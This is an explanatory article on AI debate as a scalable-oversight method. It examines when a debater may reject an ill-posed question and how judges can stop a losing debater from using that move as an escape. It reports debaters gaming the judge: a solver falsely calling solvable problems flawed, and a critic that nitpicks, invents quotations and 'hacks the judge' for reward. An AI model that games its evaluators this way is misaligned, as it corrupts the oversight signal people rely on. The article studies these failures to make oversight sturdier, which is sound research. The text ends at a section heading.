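# Rejecting the Question in AI Debate Training: The Incentive Problem and How Judges Can Score the Move

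## How debate training works, and why a debater may need to reject the question

In debate training, two artificial intelligence (AI) systems argue before a judge, and training rewards each for winning. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers proposed the method to address a problem they call scalable oversight. As AI systems come to know more than their supervisors, the supervisors can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one by looking at it, and a system that depends on their approval may learn to give answers that only look good. In a debate, a second system of about equal ability looks for flaws in the first system's answer. The judge then has to follow an argument, which is easier than solving the problem.

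This setup assumes that the question has a correct answer. Many questions ask about an event that never happened or depend on a word with two meanings, and if two debaters each defend an answer to such a question, both are defending a mistake. A debater should be able to claim instead that the question has no proper answer as asked, a move called a question rejection. But a debater assigned the worse side of a sound question can make the same claim, and a judge who cannot tell the two cases apart will sometimes reward the wrong debater.

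### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the game in five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss (+1 for a win and -1 for a loss, say), and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

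Irving and colleagues' running example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice opens with Alaska and Bob with Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. By then the judge has seen a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The path is still informative because each debater chose its steps expecting the strongest reply. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who can only count the final score still learns something about the opening moves by watching two strong players finish a game.

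The proposal rests on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and treats whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. If it does, a debater does best by opening with the true answer, and training should push both debaters towards honesty. After training, one can stop at step 2 and take the answer without running the debate, so the opening answer is what training is meant to improve.

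A theorem supports the optimism. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm that reads a statement and returns true or false. If this algorithm judges answers directly, it can settle the problems in the class NP, roughly those whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters arguing in front of it, it can settle everything in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, which includes any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But every problem in either class has a yes-or-no answer by definition, so the theorem addresses how hard a question debate can handle and doesn't cover questions that have no answer.

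### Chosen and assigned positions

In the 2018 game, the debaters choose what to argue for. Irving and colleagues considered this an advantage over courtrooms and debating contests, because no debater has to lie and both may take the same side. An answer can be any sentence of moderate length, and the sample instruction to the judge is to pick the agent that "said the most useful true thing". Nothing in those rules stops a debater from opening by saying that the question rests on a mistake, or its opponent from agreeing. The judge may also punish a debater for a misleading statement that its opponent exposed, even though this leaves the original question unanswered.

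In most experiments since then, the experimenter has instead assigned each debater one of two answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave one language model the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question and another the most tempting wrong answer, and noted in a footnote that they had implemented the 2018 idea differently. Irving and colleagues had already given the practical reason for assigning sides when they planned their own experiments. Human debaters who chose their own answers might both choose to be honest. If one must defend the truth and the other a falsehood, the experimenter can count how often the truth wins.

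Language models pose the same problem. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) worried that models trained to be truthful would exploit loose wording to drift towards a shared position and end up saying the same thing in different words. They therefore required each debater to reason throughout from a general stance that matched its assigned statement. This precaution is sensible in an experiment about persuasion, but it also rules out the case where the debaters converge because the dispute was badly worded.

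### What current prompts leave out

The published prompts leave little room to reject the question. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about short stories. Its prompts told both the debaters and the judge that the question "has a single correct answer", and told the judge that it had to make a decision. The judge could answer only with a debater's name and a confidence between 50% and 100%. The reward for a speech was the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side. A judge that found the question meaningless could only return 50%, which is also the right response to a good question that both sides have argued equally well.

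That model is old now, but later prompts are at least as strict. In a paper published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and told them, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement." This applied even where the statement conflicted with what the model already knew. The judge had to choose Statement 1 or Statement 2, though it could report a confidence as low as zero. Carro and colleagues did not train any models, so no model learned anything from the prohibition.

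Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained their debaters and did not assign them answers. A solver worked through a competition-style mathematics problem, and a critic then attacked the solution before a weaker judge. This is closer to the 2018 game, except that the solver's prompt included the sentence "All questions are solvable." A response without a final answer in the required format received a negative reward instead of the judge's score, so a solver that only rejected the problem would have been penalized even if the judge had agreed with it.

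These experimenters' instructions were, however, close to true of the questions they used. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated unambiguous. Arnesen and colleagues drew on the same subset, and Kenton and colleagues had a reference answer for every problem. The results are therefore about well-posed questions, meaning questions that have a best answer as worded. The questions people ask a deployed system are not filtered this way.

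### How a question can be defective

An ill-posed question has no single proper answer as worded. The most common case is probably a false presupposition. "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" assumes a second prize, but he won only one, so every year is wrong. A question can also be ambiguous. "How many numbers satisfy x⁴ = 1?" has two answers if "numbers" means real numbers (1 and -1) and four if it means complex numbers (also i and -i). The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to raise this kind of doubt about the wording of problems, a habit they describe as nitpicking. Someone rewarded for finding a second reading can find one in almost any sentence, but the context usually makes clear which reading the asker meant.

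A question can also omit a detail needed to answer it. "What is the right dose of paracetamol for a child?" has only one reading, but the dose depends on the child's weight, which is missing. Other questions involve options that are incomparable. If someone has no way of weighing wilderness against warm beaches, there may be no answer to whether Alaska or Bali is the better holiday for them.

An ill-posed question is different from one whose answer nobody knows. "How many prime numbers are there below 2¹⁰⁰⁰?" is well-posed and has exactly one right answer, but no one knows it. A rough test is whether someone who knew every fact could answer the question. That person could give the number of primes immediately, but still couldn't name the year of Einstein's second prize. Ignorance calls for more information or computing, while an ill-posed question needs the asker to repair it by dropping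 the assumption, picking a reading or supplying the weight. Sometimes the only safe reply is to tell the asker what they have misunderstood.

Ignorance and a defect in the question can be hard to tell apart. If a question asks for the right dose for one particular child without stating the child's weight, the debater is simply ignorant, because that child has a weight and so there is a right dose. Irving and colleagues also treat incomparable options as a case of ignorance. In their example, Alice argues that the vacation question is hard to answer with confidence because Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar, and they would have the judge reward a debater that admits ignorance and justifies it. But if the two places really are incomparable for this traveller, there is no fact that Alice fails to know, so it seems better to count the case as a defect in the question.

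### What a forced side teaches

Suppose the Einstein question is used in debate training under the usual rules. Alice has to defend 1925 and Bob 1935. The judge, told that one of them is right, picks the better-argued year, and the winner is rewarded for a false answer. Bob is supposed to expose Alice's falsehood, but he has no reason to point out that there was no second prize, because that would refute his own answer too. The claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute assumes an opponent who gains by refuting them. When the question contains a false presupposition, neither debater gains by refuting it, because both answers depend on it.

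What the model learns from this depends on the version of the game. If debaters choose their answers but may not reject the question, training shapes their opening answers. It favours the openings that win, which give a definite year and supporting detail and show no doubt. A model trained this way will answer users' confused questions confidently. If the experimenter assigns the answers, the model learns to defend the year it is given with conviction, but not which year to give. That fault is milder but still undesirable.

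The judge can limit how much training rewards style on a defective question. Arnesen and colleagues compared pairs of speeches for the same side and trained the model towards the one that left the judge more confident, so a judge that stayed at 50% throughout would have favoured neither speech. But a judge that believes a true answer exists has some reason to move from 50%, and any movement then rewards style. This is an inference from the reward rules, because the experiments used datasets that screen out defective questions and so could not have measured the effect.

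### Debate research in 2025 and 2026

Debate is now an established research programme with mixed results. In 2025 the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, for a system trained by debate. They judged the argument weak with current techniques. One obstacle they discuss is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. Another is ambiguity, since a debater might make a bad argument look valid by defining the same term differently in different parts of its argument.

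UK AISI left questions involving value judgements out of the sketch. It also described two mechanisms that resemble question rejection. In a protocol called prover-estimator debate, a query gets no answer if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims would change the result. In another proposal, debaters could block queries on which they expect human judges to be biased. Both mechanisms guard against failures of the judging process, and a well-posed question could trigger either one.

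The evidence on judges is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while AI judges gained little in most settings and sometimes got worse. Kenton and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) for the finding that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) showed theoretically that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose what else their arguments convey.

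Kenton and colleagues report the most encouraging training result. In their comparison runs, a solver with no critic learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the answer key. The gain at the peak is small, comes from mathematics alone, and depended on a strict word limit for the critic. The solver without a critic also learned to declare the problem flawed, one of several tricks associated with high reward for wrong answers. The solver with a critic still did this occasionally, although its prompt ruled out the possibility and every problem had a reference answer.

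## Why a losing debater retreats to rejecting the question

Every problem given to the solver that Kenton and colleagues trained had an answer, so the solver was wrong when it called a problem flawed. It probably did so because the claim sometimes convinced the judge. The researchers who proposed debate in 2018 anticipated a similar problem and suggested a rule to guard against it. But even under that rule, a debater that is likely to lose still has an incentive to reject the question.

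### The 2018 rule on admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues expected debate to leave some questions unsettled, because sometimes neither debater knows the answer and sometimes the argument for it is too long to fit into a debate. If the debaters had to answer anyway, the judge could not tell their guesses from knowledge. They therefore wanted the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if it also argued successfully that the ignorance was justified. They added this condition because debate "is useless if an agent can successfully admit ignorance to any question".

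In the vacation debate, Bob can answer Alice's claim that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, but he has to find an advantage of Bali that holds even after the judge has considered everything in Alaska's favour, including advantages that are hard to weigh against it. For example, if the traveller's doctor has ordered warm weather, Alaska's wilderness doesn't matter and Alice's claim fails.

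The rule is easiest to apply in a board game. Suppose the debate is about who wins a game under perfect play, and the debaters may make only 100 moves. Alice says the game will run too long to resolve. They then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be settled; otherwise, Alice has shown that it could not. She can't succeed just by pointing out that very long games are possible. Irving and colleagues note that mathematicians have constructed games of Go lasting more than 10⁴⁷ moves, but professional games hardly ever pass 400, so the possibility of very long games has no bearing on the result. An ambiguity can likewise be unimportant if both readings of a word lead to the same answer.

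Ordinary questions have no move counter, so whether Alice's plea succeeds depends on what the judge makes of it. Irving and colleagues warned that the resulting balance is "measurable only in part". If the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything, the designers would notice, because debaters would plead ignorance all the time. They might not notice the opposite failure, where Alice gives a confident answer she should have withheld and Bob can't win by pointing this out, because that debate looks like any other with a winner. Even overuse is obvious only when it is extreme. If debaters plead ignorance on 15% of questions, someone still has to find out how many of those pleas were justified.

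Irving and colleagues wrote the rule for claims of ignorance rather than defective questions, but the same danger applies. If rejecting the question always worked, it would help a debater who has a bad answer as much as one who was asked a bad question.

### The contest moves to the wording

An early critic of the proposal argued that the rule only changes what the debaters fight about. If they are shown a photograph of an animal that is genetically a cat but looks and behaves like a dog, Alice has to argue that it is a cat and Bob that it is a dog. They agree on all the facts, so the winner is whoever gets the judge to accept a definition that favors their side, which is easier if the judge doesn't notice that there is a choice of definitions.

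On this view, the vacation question has a similar problem because it has too many right answers. After a good speech about wilderness, the traveller will sincerely say that they have always been an explorer and that Alaska suits them best, but a good speech about temples would lead them to choose Bali just as sincerely. If Alice sees that she will lose because of the passport, she can stress how ambiguous the question is. Bob will insist that it is clear, and the judge will have to rule on that instead. Both can argue their side plausibly, because most questions are a little ambiguous and few are hopelessly so.

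Some readers thought debate has more ways to respond than this objection allows. One suggested that Bob could show that the question can be made precise. If someone claims that there is no principled way to measure the area of a circle, the right response is to explain integration, and perhaps a theory of enjoyable holidays could do the same for the question about Bali. The reader conceded that this would only show that fewer questions are ill-posed than people think. Debaters would still have an incentive to manipulate, and there is some danger in letting an AI system routinely teach its judge how to think about a question.

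Another suggestion was to let a debater answer that the traveller could be convinced of either destination. This may well be the most accurate answer, but it is hard to show in a single debate. The judge has to hear one case first, may be persuaded by it, and will then deny that the other case could have succeeded. A third AI system could address this by predicting, before the debate, which destination the judge will choose if Alaska's case comes first and which if Bali's does. The predictions stay hidden until the debate is over. If they prove accurate over many debates, they are evidence of how much the verdict depends on presentation.

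That would be useful to know, but it measures how persuadable the judge is, and judges can be persuaded of wrong answers to well-posed questions too. A judge who knows no mathematics might accept either of two figures for the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, depending on which debater spoke first. So the forecasts could show that a verdict is unreliable without showing that the question is defective.

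The objection does not prove that the 2018 rule fails. If judges were very good at telling a defective question from a sound one, shifting the debate to whether the question is defective would do no harm and might even help. The harm depends on how often judges get this wrong and what a debater stands to lose by challenging a sound question.

### What a free retreat is worth

A small model makes the incentive easier to see. It is only an illustration and does not come from the published work on debate.

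Suppose a question is well posed, and a win scores +1 and a loss scores -1. If a debater argues the merits, meaning that it defends an answer to the question as asked, it wins with probability p. Its expected score is then p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1.

Now allow the debater to reject the question. Let b be the false acceptance rate, the probability that the judge upholds a rejection of a well-posed question. Suppose also that the rules are lenient. If the judge upholds the rejection, the debate ends in a draw worth 0. If the judge turns it down, the two sides go back to the merits as though nothing had happened. The expected score from rejecting is

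b × 0 + (1 - b)(2p - 1) = (1 - b)(2p - 1).

Rejecting the question first gains a debater b(1 - 2p) over arguing the merits straight away. This gain is positive whenever p is below one half and b is above zero. A debater with a 10% chance of winning (p = 0.1), facing a judge who wrongly upholds one rejection in five (b = 0.2), expects a score of -0.80 on the merits and -0.64 if it rejects first.

| Chance of winning on the merits (p) | Arguing the merits | Rejecting first, with b = 0.2 | Gain from rejecting |
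|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | -0.80 | -0.64 | +0.16 |
| 0.3 | -0.40 | -0.32 | +0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.40 | +0.32 | -0.08 |
| 0.9 | +0.80 | +0.64 | -0.16 |

The worse the debater's position, the more it gains by rejecting the question. Only perfect judging removes the incentive. With b at 0.01, the debater in the first row still gains 0.008, although such a small advantage might be lost in the noise of training. If the rules allow several attempts, the gains add up. Five attempts, each with an independent 20% chance of success, would improve the same debater's expected score from -0.80 to about -0.26. This overstates the gain, since a judge who has just turned down one rejection will probably be more suspicious of the next.

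Because the game is zero-sum, the opponent loses whatever the retreating debater gains. A debater with a correct answer and a 90% chance of winning sees its expected score fall from 0.80 to 0.64. The advantage of opening with the winning answer rather than the losing one falls from 1.6 to 1.28. In general, the retreat reduces the reward for being right, which is the reason for holding the debate, by the fraction b.

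The 2018 game penalizes other changes of mind much more heavily. When Bob counters Alice's answer of Alaska with Bali, she cannot reply "Wait, no…Hawaii!", because abandoning her answer concedes that Bali beat it. Irving and colleagues accepted that this rule is unnatural in human conversation, where people learn as they talk, but it keeps the debate on one line of argument. A debater that rejects the question halfway through also abandons its answer, but under lenient rules it gets a draw or another chance to argue, whereas switching to Hawaii would have lost.

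The model leaves out some effects of a failed rejection. The attempt uses up words, which matters when a critic has only 100, and it may make the debater less credible. It could also help the debater if the judge turns it down but still has some doubt. A penalty for failed rejections would change the incentive, and without one a debater that is behind has little reason not to try rejecting the question.

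### Evasive debaters in OpenAI's 2019 experiments

People did much the same thing in experiments that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described debates about short, confusing physics puzzles. One person defended the correct answer and another defended a clearly worse one, before a judge who was not a physicist. In the early, free-text debates, the dishonest debater often avoided being pinned down by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them, or claiming that a question "wasn't well-specified enough to answer". The debates did not work reliably even with very capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

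One exchange was about whether the water level changes when a floating iceberg melts. The honest debater asked whether the level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant, then added a question of their own. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was pretending not to understand in order to stall and take control of the discussion.

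A judge would have trouble spotting the diversion because a careful physicist might have asked for the same clarification. The question does have two readings, but the water level stays the same on both, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water whatever its density. The judge would have needed to know this already to see that the request was a diversion, and the debate was supposed to supply that knowledge.

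This evidence is informal, since Barnes and colleagues were trying to fix their rules quickly and did not report how often the tactic appeared or succeeded. The dishonest debater was also dodging an opponent's question within the debate, which is a smaller move than rejecting the question under debate. Still, someone who had to defend a bad answer found the tactic without training or prompting, and the judges had trouble with it.

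Barnes and colleagues could not simply penalise vagueness, because honest debaters are vague too. With a limit of 250 characters, even "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean several things, depending on whether it included the air trapped in the ice. They instead used cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent taken from earlier in the debate. The opponent might reply that a claim is "framed in the wrong way" and is neither true nor false. They argued that it could then no longer use the claim in its own argument, since the honest debater can show the judge the reply. This should work well for claims that the opponent needs later. It works less well against a debater that rejects the main question, because that debater is no longer trying to establish an answer and may not need the claim.

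Barnes and colleagues also noticed an incentive like the one in the model. Under their rules, a debater could object to part of the other side's argument, and the dispute over that objection could decide the whole debate. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning would want to raise any objection with more than a 10% chance of success. The objection has to beat the debater's existing odds because the debater stakes the whole debate on it. In the lenient model, where retreating carries no penalty, any chance above zero is enough.

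A proposed rule for catching debaters who change their story had a similar problem. A debater could accuse the other side of changing an answer to suit the moment, and would win outright if a teammate then correctly picked which of two answers came from someone who had not seen the later discussion. A commenter on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time. A team that thought its chance of persuading the judge was below 50% should therefore make the accusation, whether or not it believed the accusation was true.

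In their follow-up, *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano noted that it is unclear whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false when France has no king. They began asking judges which of two answers to a question was better, instead of whether claims were true. This lets a valid rejection win, since "France has no king" is a better answer than "yes" or "no". But a debater who is losing on a sound question can also reject it, and the judge then has to decide whether the objection is valid.

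### Valid rejections also come from the losing side

Both good and bad rejections can come from a debater that accepts a question, falls behind, and only then calls it defective, though a judge might reasonably be suspicious of that sequence.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the year of Einstein's second Nobel Prize, and Alice's case for 1925 is going better than Bob's for 1935. Alice has no reason to mention that there was only one prize, because she would be exchanging a probable win for a draw. Bob has every reason to mention it, and if he does so only once he is losing, he will still be right. Alice's objections are also very weak evidence about whether he is right, because she will dispute the rejection as long as she expects to win on the original question.

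Barnes and colleagues had a similar experience in 2019 while choosing their puzzles. They report that several questions looked promising until they tried to construct the dishonest arguments and realised that the question was underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for a different answer. Having to defend the wrong side had made them look for problems with the question, and sometimes they found real ones.

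The rarer ill-posed questions are, the less a judge should trust the rejections it upholds. Suppose that 5% of questions are ill-posed, that the losing debater always rejects the question, and that the judge upholds 80% of rejections when the question is ill-posed (the valid acceptance rate, a) and 20% when it is well-posed (b). Out of 1,000 debates, 50 concern ill-posed questions, and the judge upholds 40 of those rejections. The other 950 concern well-posed questions, and the judge wrongly upholds 190. Of the 230 upheld rejections, 40 are valid, or about 17%.

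The judge in this example is still somewhat useful. Only 5% of all rejections were valid, and the judge's decision to uphold one more than tripled the odds that it was valid. But most of the rejections it upheld were still invalid, because sound questions produce nineteen times as many losing debaters as defective ones. If 20% of the questions were ill-posed, the same judge would be right about half of the rejections it upheld. With ill-posed questions at 5%, b would have to fall to about 0.04 for the same result. A judge that looks fairly good on a test set with equal numbers of sound and defective questions could therefore do badly in training, where most questions are sound.

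The losing debater won't always reject the question. If debaters rejected defective questions more often than sound ones, a larger share of rejections would be valid. But under the lenient rules they have no incentive to be selective, apart from any difference in how likely the judge is to agree with the rejection.

### How self-play raises the false acceptance rate

The model treats b as a fixed property of the judge, but during training b also depends on which rejections the debaters choose. Suppose a debater can complain that a word is ambiguous, which fools the judge 30% of the time, or that a premise is false, which fools it 5% of the time. If the debater uses both equally often, b averages 17.5%. Training rewards fooling the judge, so the debater will learn to prefer the first complaint and b will climb towards 30%, even though the judge has not changed. The debater may then find a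 third complaint that fools the judge even more often.

The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained followed part of this path. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, and one of its two main strategies was to object to the wording of the problem. These objections seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but they didn't need a majority to earn a reward. Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge eight times and rewarded the critic according to its share of the votes, so a quibble that won two votes earned 0.25, while an honest concession that won none earned nothing. Small rewards like this, repeated over many problems, can be enough to establish a habit.

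Telling the critic to behave better made no lasting difference. One prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and ignoring minor issues, while another asked for the strongest available evidence against the solution. Critics trained under both prompts developed the same adversarial, nitpicking style. An instruction to reject questions only in good faith would probably fail too if the reward favoured rejecting them in bad faith.

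Weak judges make matters worse. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and kept its response under fifty words, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, which easily swayed the judge. These tricks may also spread quickly. In their experiments, learning to convince the judge carried over to unseen problems more easily than learning to solve them did. They suggest this is because a judge makes the same exploitable mistakes on many questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. Rejecting the question may spread in the same way, since a debater can say "It depends what you mean by that" in response to almost any question.

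Self-play also trains the opponent, which could push b back down. Arnesen and colleagues expect debates between stronger models to produce more accurate judgments as long as the models' ability to refute arguments keeps up with their ability to make them. A solver that keeps meeting the same complaint about real and complex numbers might learn to state which it means, or to explain why the context settles it. Results from Kenton and colleagues give some support to the idea that b may not keep rising. With their standard judge and a 100-word limit, later versions of the critic stopped doing consistently better against a given solver after roughly the first quarter of training. But this depended heavily on the word limit. Kenton and colleagues say in their commentary that without one, the critic hacked the judge and accuracy collapsed.

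There is little direct evidence on what happens when debaters can avoid a loss by taking a draw. Kenton and colleagues mention that preliminary runs permitting draws did no better than training without a critic. We would expect this result if losing debaters retreated to draws, though draws could also have weakened the training signal in other ways.

Kenton and colleagues accept in principle that the critic may exaggerate or even lie as long as the solver's first answer improves, because they keep only that answer after training. But they call the content of their critic's actual critiques perhaps the most pressing limitation of the work, and worry that the limits needed to stop the critic hacking the judge may also keep out substantive criticism. Their defence of a dishonest critic also doesn't cover the solver, whose first answer is the one users will see. If the solver learns to open by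 calling hard problems flawed, discarding the rest of the debate will not remove the habit.

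## What a debater must show before a rejection counts

A losing debater gains from rejecting a sound question because the judge sometimes accepts the rejection. The judge could accept fewer of these rejections by requiring proof instead of plausibility alone. Each rejection could be checked in four steps.

1. The rejecting debater names one defect and points to the words it affects.
2. It shows the defect. For an ambiguity, it gives two readings that a reasonable asker could have meant and the different answer each leads to. For a false presupposition, it states the assumption and shows that it is false.
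3. The opponent may dispute this. It may also offer a repaired question, one the asker would accept as what they wanted to know, and answer it.
4. The judge decides which debater's response serves the asker better.

This sequence combines ideas from several sources, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The demand for proof extends Irving and colleagues' rule that a debater who pleads ignorance must argue for it successfully. The final comparison comes from Barnes and Christiano's 2020 protocol. Naming the defect draws on published ideas about holding debaters to what they have said, though these were not originally applied to rejections. The repaired question develops the suggestion that Bob could answer a charge of vagueness by making the question precise, and no published protocol seems to include it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes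 the nuances of debate protocols as a less explored part of the research.

### Naming one defect

A debater that says only "this question is confused" gives its opponent nothing specific to attack. If the opponent shows that the wording is clear, the debater can object to the premise instead, and then to a missing detail.

Irving and colleagues considered a similar problem in a thought experiment about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake in the proof is in one particular lemma. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Alice can't then reject the theorem, or anything it depends on, because she has already said where the first mistake is. A judge can hold her to that without knowing the mathematics.

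Their one experiment suggests how much it can help an honest debater if the liar has to commit to an answer. Two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a simple image classifier that saw nothing else. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels revealed in total, the honest agent won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could win by leading the judge to any wrong digit. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The experiment involved no language, and the uncommitted liar could change its answer, whereas a debater rejecting a question would change its objection. But being free to change seems likely to give both the same kind of advantage.

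The requirement could hurt an honest debater that notices a real problem but gives it the wrong label. For example, a debater might call the question about a child's paracetamol dose ambiguous when the question is missing the child's weight. The judge should therefore hold the debater to the words it pointed to and the problem it described, and ignore whether it chose the right label.

### Why the burden falls on the rejecting debater

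A debater who rejects a question can fairly be asked to identify a specific defect in it, because one example is enough to support the claim. To prove that the question was sound, the debater defending an answer would have to rule out every alternative reading, false assumption and missing detail. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, showed how badly debate can handle claims of this form. In their mathematical model, the debaters reveal facts one at a time to a judge with limited patience. If an answer is right only because many facts all hold, the honest debater has to reveal every one of them, while its opponent only has to avoid helping. If there are too few rounds, the judge can end up with the wrong answer.

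Kovařík and Carey also describe how a debater can stall by revealing an unlikely problem that destroys the judge's confidence in the right answer. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal the equally unlikely fact that fixes it. In a worse version, one such argument takes the honest debater several turns to answer, and the judge may run out of patience first. An unsupported rejection works in much the same way. Calling a term vague takes a few words, but explaining why the vagueness doesn't matter takes many more. A debater that must also give the two readings and the answer under each has to do some of that work itself.

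Unless the judge demands support for claims, a debater can do better by saying less. One critic of debate imagined two AI systems arguing about the sum of a long list of numbers before a judge who punishes the first false statement. The first system gives a total and refuses to explain it, because any further claim would give its opponent something to attack. A debater that rejected the question in one sentence and said nothing more would be just as safe.

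### What counts as showing a defect

An ambiguous word matters only if its two readings lead to different answers. A debater that had to state the water level under both readings of the iceberg question would find that it was the same. This condition should remove many false rejections, because the opponent can check each stated answer separately. It is harder to check whether a reasonable asker could have meant either reading, and judges will probably make more mistakes about that.

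A debater can often turn a false presupposition into a separate question. In Barnes and Christiano's protocol, each debater supports its answer with several subquestions and their answers, and its opponent may propose different answers. Bob could ask how many Nobel Prizes Einstein won and answer "one". The dispute would then be about a fact that someone can look up.

A debater can show that a question is missing a detail by giving two possible values for it and the answer for each, such as two weights for the child and the dose for each. Showing that two options are incomparable is harder, because the asker must have no way to weigh one against the other, and there may be no short proof of that. The best available evidence may be that the opponent tried to compare the options and failed, which is how Irving and colleagues would test Alice's plea about Bali and Alaska.

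The judge should also require the demonstration to be short. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often build obfuscated arguments, so long that any single step someone checked was almost certain to be right. A debater could defend a false rejection the same way, with a long analysis of the question's hidden assumptions. That would be harder in the few sentences needed to state two readings and two answers.

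### Letting someone else define the words

Debaters can agree that a phrase has two meanings and still disagree about which one the asker intended. Barnes and Christiano had this problem with their physics puzzles, where the debaters were sometimes unsure what they could assume. Because longer explanations of each puzzle would still have left some ambiguity, Barnes and Christiano added a question-definer, a person who tells the debaters what the original wording means.

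The question-definer knows about as much physics as the judge, and sees the debaters' questions about the wording but not the debate. They can read other puzzles from the same collection to learn what simplifications are usual, but they don't see the answer to the puzzle under debate. If a debater pretends not to understand the question, the question-definer rules on what it means, and the debater loses that excuse. The question-definer can't easily favour one side, because they don't know which reading would help which debater.

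This also eliminates valid rejections based on ambiguity, since the question has only one meaning after the ruling. Barnes and Christiano wanted this result because they thought disputes about definitions were mostly an artefact of their experimental setup. A textbook puzzle usually does have an intended meaning. But a user of a deployed system may never have noticed that their question had two readings, so they may have intended neither in particular. If someone chooses a reading for them during training, the debaters learn to rely on an assumption the user never sees. One remedy would be to let the question-definer reply that the wording doesn't settle the matter, which would support the rejection.

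A ruling on what a question means cannot make its false presupposition true. For example, Einstein won only one Nobel Prize, however precisely the question-definer explains what "Einstein's second Nobel Prize" means.

### Questioning an earlier copy

In the cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues designed, the earlier copy of a debater has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning later became convenient.

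Their example involves counting prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When pressed for details, it claims that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two are 5 and 7, but this range overlaps with the one below it and the debater has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, only 7 is left. The honest debater asks an earlier copy to define the word using inequality signs. The copy says greater than 5 and at most 10, so the claim about two primes is false. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the overlap.

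Each question and answer can be up to 200 characters. The exchange happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on it unless a debater quotes it. A debater may ask the same question about ten times and quote whichever reply it likes, so inconsistent answers are risky.

If Bob opened with an answer and now says the question has no clear meaning, Alice can ask a copy of Bob, as he was at the opening, what he took the question to mean. If the copy gives one reading without hesitation, she can quote it. This is fairly weak evidence, because Bob may have noticed a real ambiguity only when he looked harder for a way out of his answer. The quote shows he has changed his mind, but the judge still has to look at the two readings.

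Barnes and colleagues also considered a copy that refuses to commit itself. In one debate, the dishonest debater argues that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement" increases and water spills over the edge of the tub. The honest debater asks whether "its" refers to the ice and the air or to the ice alone.

If the copy answers "the ice alone", the honest debater can show that the conclusion doesn't follow, because spilling depends on the total displacement. If the copy includes the air, the honest debater can point out that the air escapes and doesn't sink lower in the water. If the copy says that neither option is right, the honest debater can rephrase the question to address the complaint and, if the copy still won't answer, show the judge the exchange as evidence of evasion. Barnes and colleagues hoped this would work but thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still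 defeat the method.

Their rule that a debater can't rely on a claim it has called wrongly framed also limits rejections. It would prevent Bob from saying both that the question has no proper answer and that, if it has one, the answer is his. If he gives up his answer and keeps the rejection, the judge still needs the demonstration.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a simpler form of questioning. In each of three rounds, after both debaters had taken their turns, the human judge could question either one, highlight an issue or request a clarification. A judge could use this turn to ask for a missing second reading. But the debater that replies has seen the whole debate and can adapt its answer, which a copy cannot do.

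### Repairing the question

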